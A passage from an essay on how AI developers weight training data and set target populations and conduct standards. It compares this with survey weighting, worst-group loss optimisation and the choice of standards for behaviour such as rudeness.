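| 50%, best for the worst-off group | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The second prediction gives up a little average accuracy to reduce the loss in B. It is also the prediction that ordinary weighting would produce for a population that is two-thirds B. Training for the worst-off group therefore still weights the data to a population, the one in which the best single prediction has the highest loss. Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023) show in *HappyMap* that this approach and Kim and colleagues' method are both special cases of a more general procedure.

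The developer has to name the groups in advance, so the method can't protect a group that nobody listed. Each group also needs enough records for the developer to measure its loss. If a large network fits all its training data, the training loss is close to zero in every group. The method then has little loss left to reduce, just as the effect of ordinary weights fades.

Minimizing the worst-group loss can also leave a model inaccurate for a group whose answers are easier to predict. When a model makes separate predictions for A and B, its loss in B is at least 0.24 because answers vary more there. With the best prediction for B, the worst-group loss stays at 0.24 for any prediction for A between 13% and 47%, even though the correct one is 30%. A developer would need a second criterion, such as average loss, to choose among these predictions for A.

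### Standards of conduct

The main difficulty with conduct is that developers have to choose the target rather than measure it in a population. Suppose 30% of real replies to angry customers are rude. A model trained on data that matched this rate would learn to be rude about as often. The developer wants a rate of zero, and no sample of human behaviour, however representative, would supply that figure. When Anthropic trained Claude on advice about ethical dilemmas, it took the standard from its written constitution.

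Official statistics also depend on chosen standards. Somebody has to set a poverty line before a statistician can estimate how many people fall below it. Once the line is set, the share below it is a fact that a survey can estimate. Testing a model's conduct is similar. Once a developer has defined rudeness and specified a set of conversations, it can estimate the share of rude replies as in an ordinary survey, with a representative sample, weights and a margin of error.

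Training is different because the developer also has to decide how much each situation matters, which no census measures. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from someone in immediate danger, and a bad answer to it does 1,000 times as much harm as one in an ordinary conversation. If both kinds of request are equally hard to learn, Rolf and colleagues' square-root rule, with harm included in the loss, gives the dangerous situations 24% of the training records. If a bad answer does only 100 times as much harm, they get 9%. These figures also assume that each kind of record helps only with its own kind of situation, which was far from true in the conduct experiments.

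### Whether a dated, stated target is enough

A defender of the survey comparison could reply that developers only need to state their target and give it a date. The target could be "health questions sent to this product from Nigeria in March 2027, 40% of them in Hausa", which is a population, unlike "everything people might ask". Pollsters do much the same when they commit to a likely electorate. Gelman welcomed the newspaper's decision to publish the demographic mix behind each Florida estimate, because readers could then judge the assumptions as well as the headline number.

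Stating several possible targets and reporting the results for each works well when a model's uses are merely uncertain. In the earlier example, the same test results that gave 86% accuracy for a 60/40 population give 83% for a 30/70 one. Reweighting the training data is more expensive, because the developer has to retrain the model. Companies that let others download their models may never learn how people use them.

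The method also works for uses that change, if somebody keeps the target up to date. When the mix of uses shifts by 20 points in a year, a target based on last year's logs may be badly wrong by the time a model is released. The developer then has to forecast the mix, as pollsters do, and should expect similar errors. Changes within cells will still require new records.

Specifying a date doesn't fix the target population when the model affects how people use it, because the mix of requests in March 2027 depends partly on which model the developer releases. The developer could define the target without reference to usage, for example as all Hausa speakers in Nigeria who have a health question and a phone. Census and survey data can help estimate that population, and it doesn't shrink when the chatbot serves people badly. But this target describes the people the developer wants to serve, so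 it is also partly a choice.

Stating a standard for a model's conduct makes it possible to measure how often the model falls short. But the standard is not an estimate, so no later count of requests could show that the developer chose the right one. A pollster's expected electorate is an estimate, which can be checked against election results. People who disagree with a conduct standard have to argue about how an AI system should behave.
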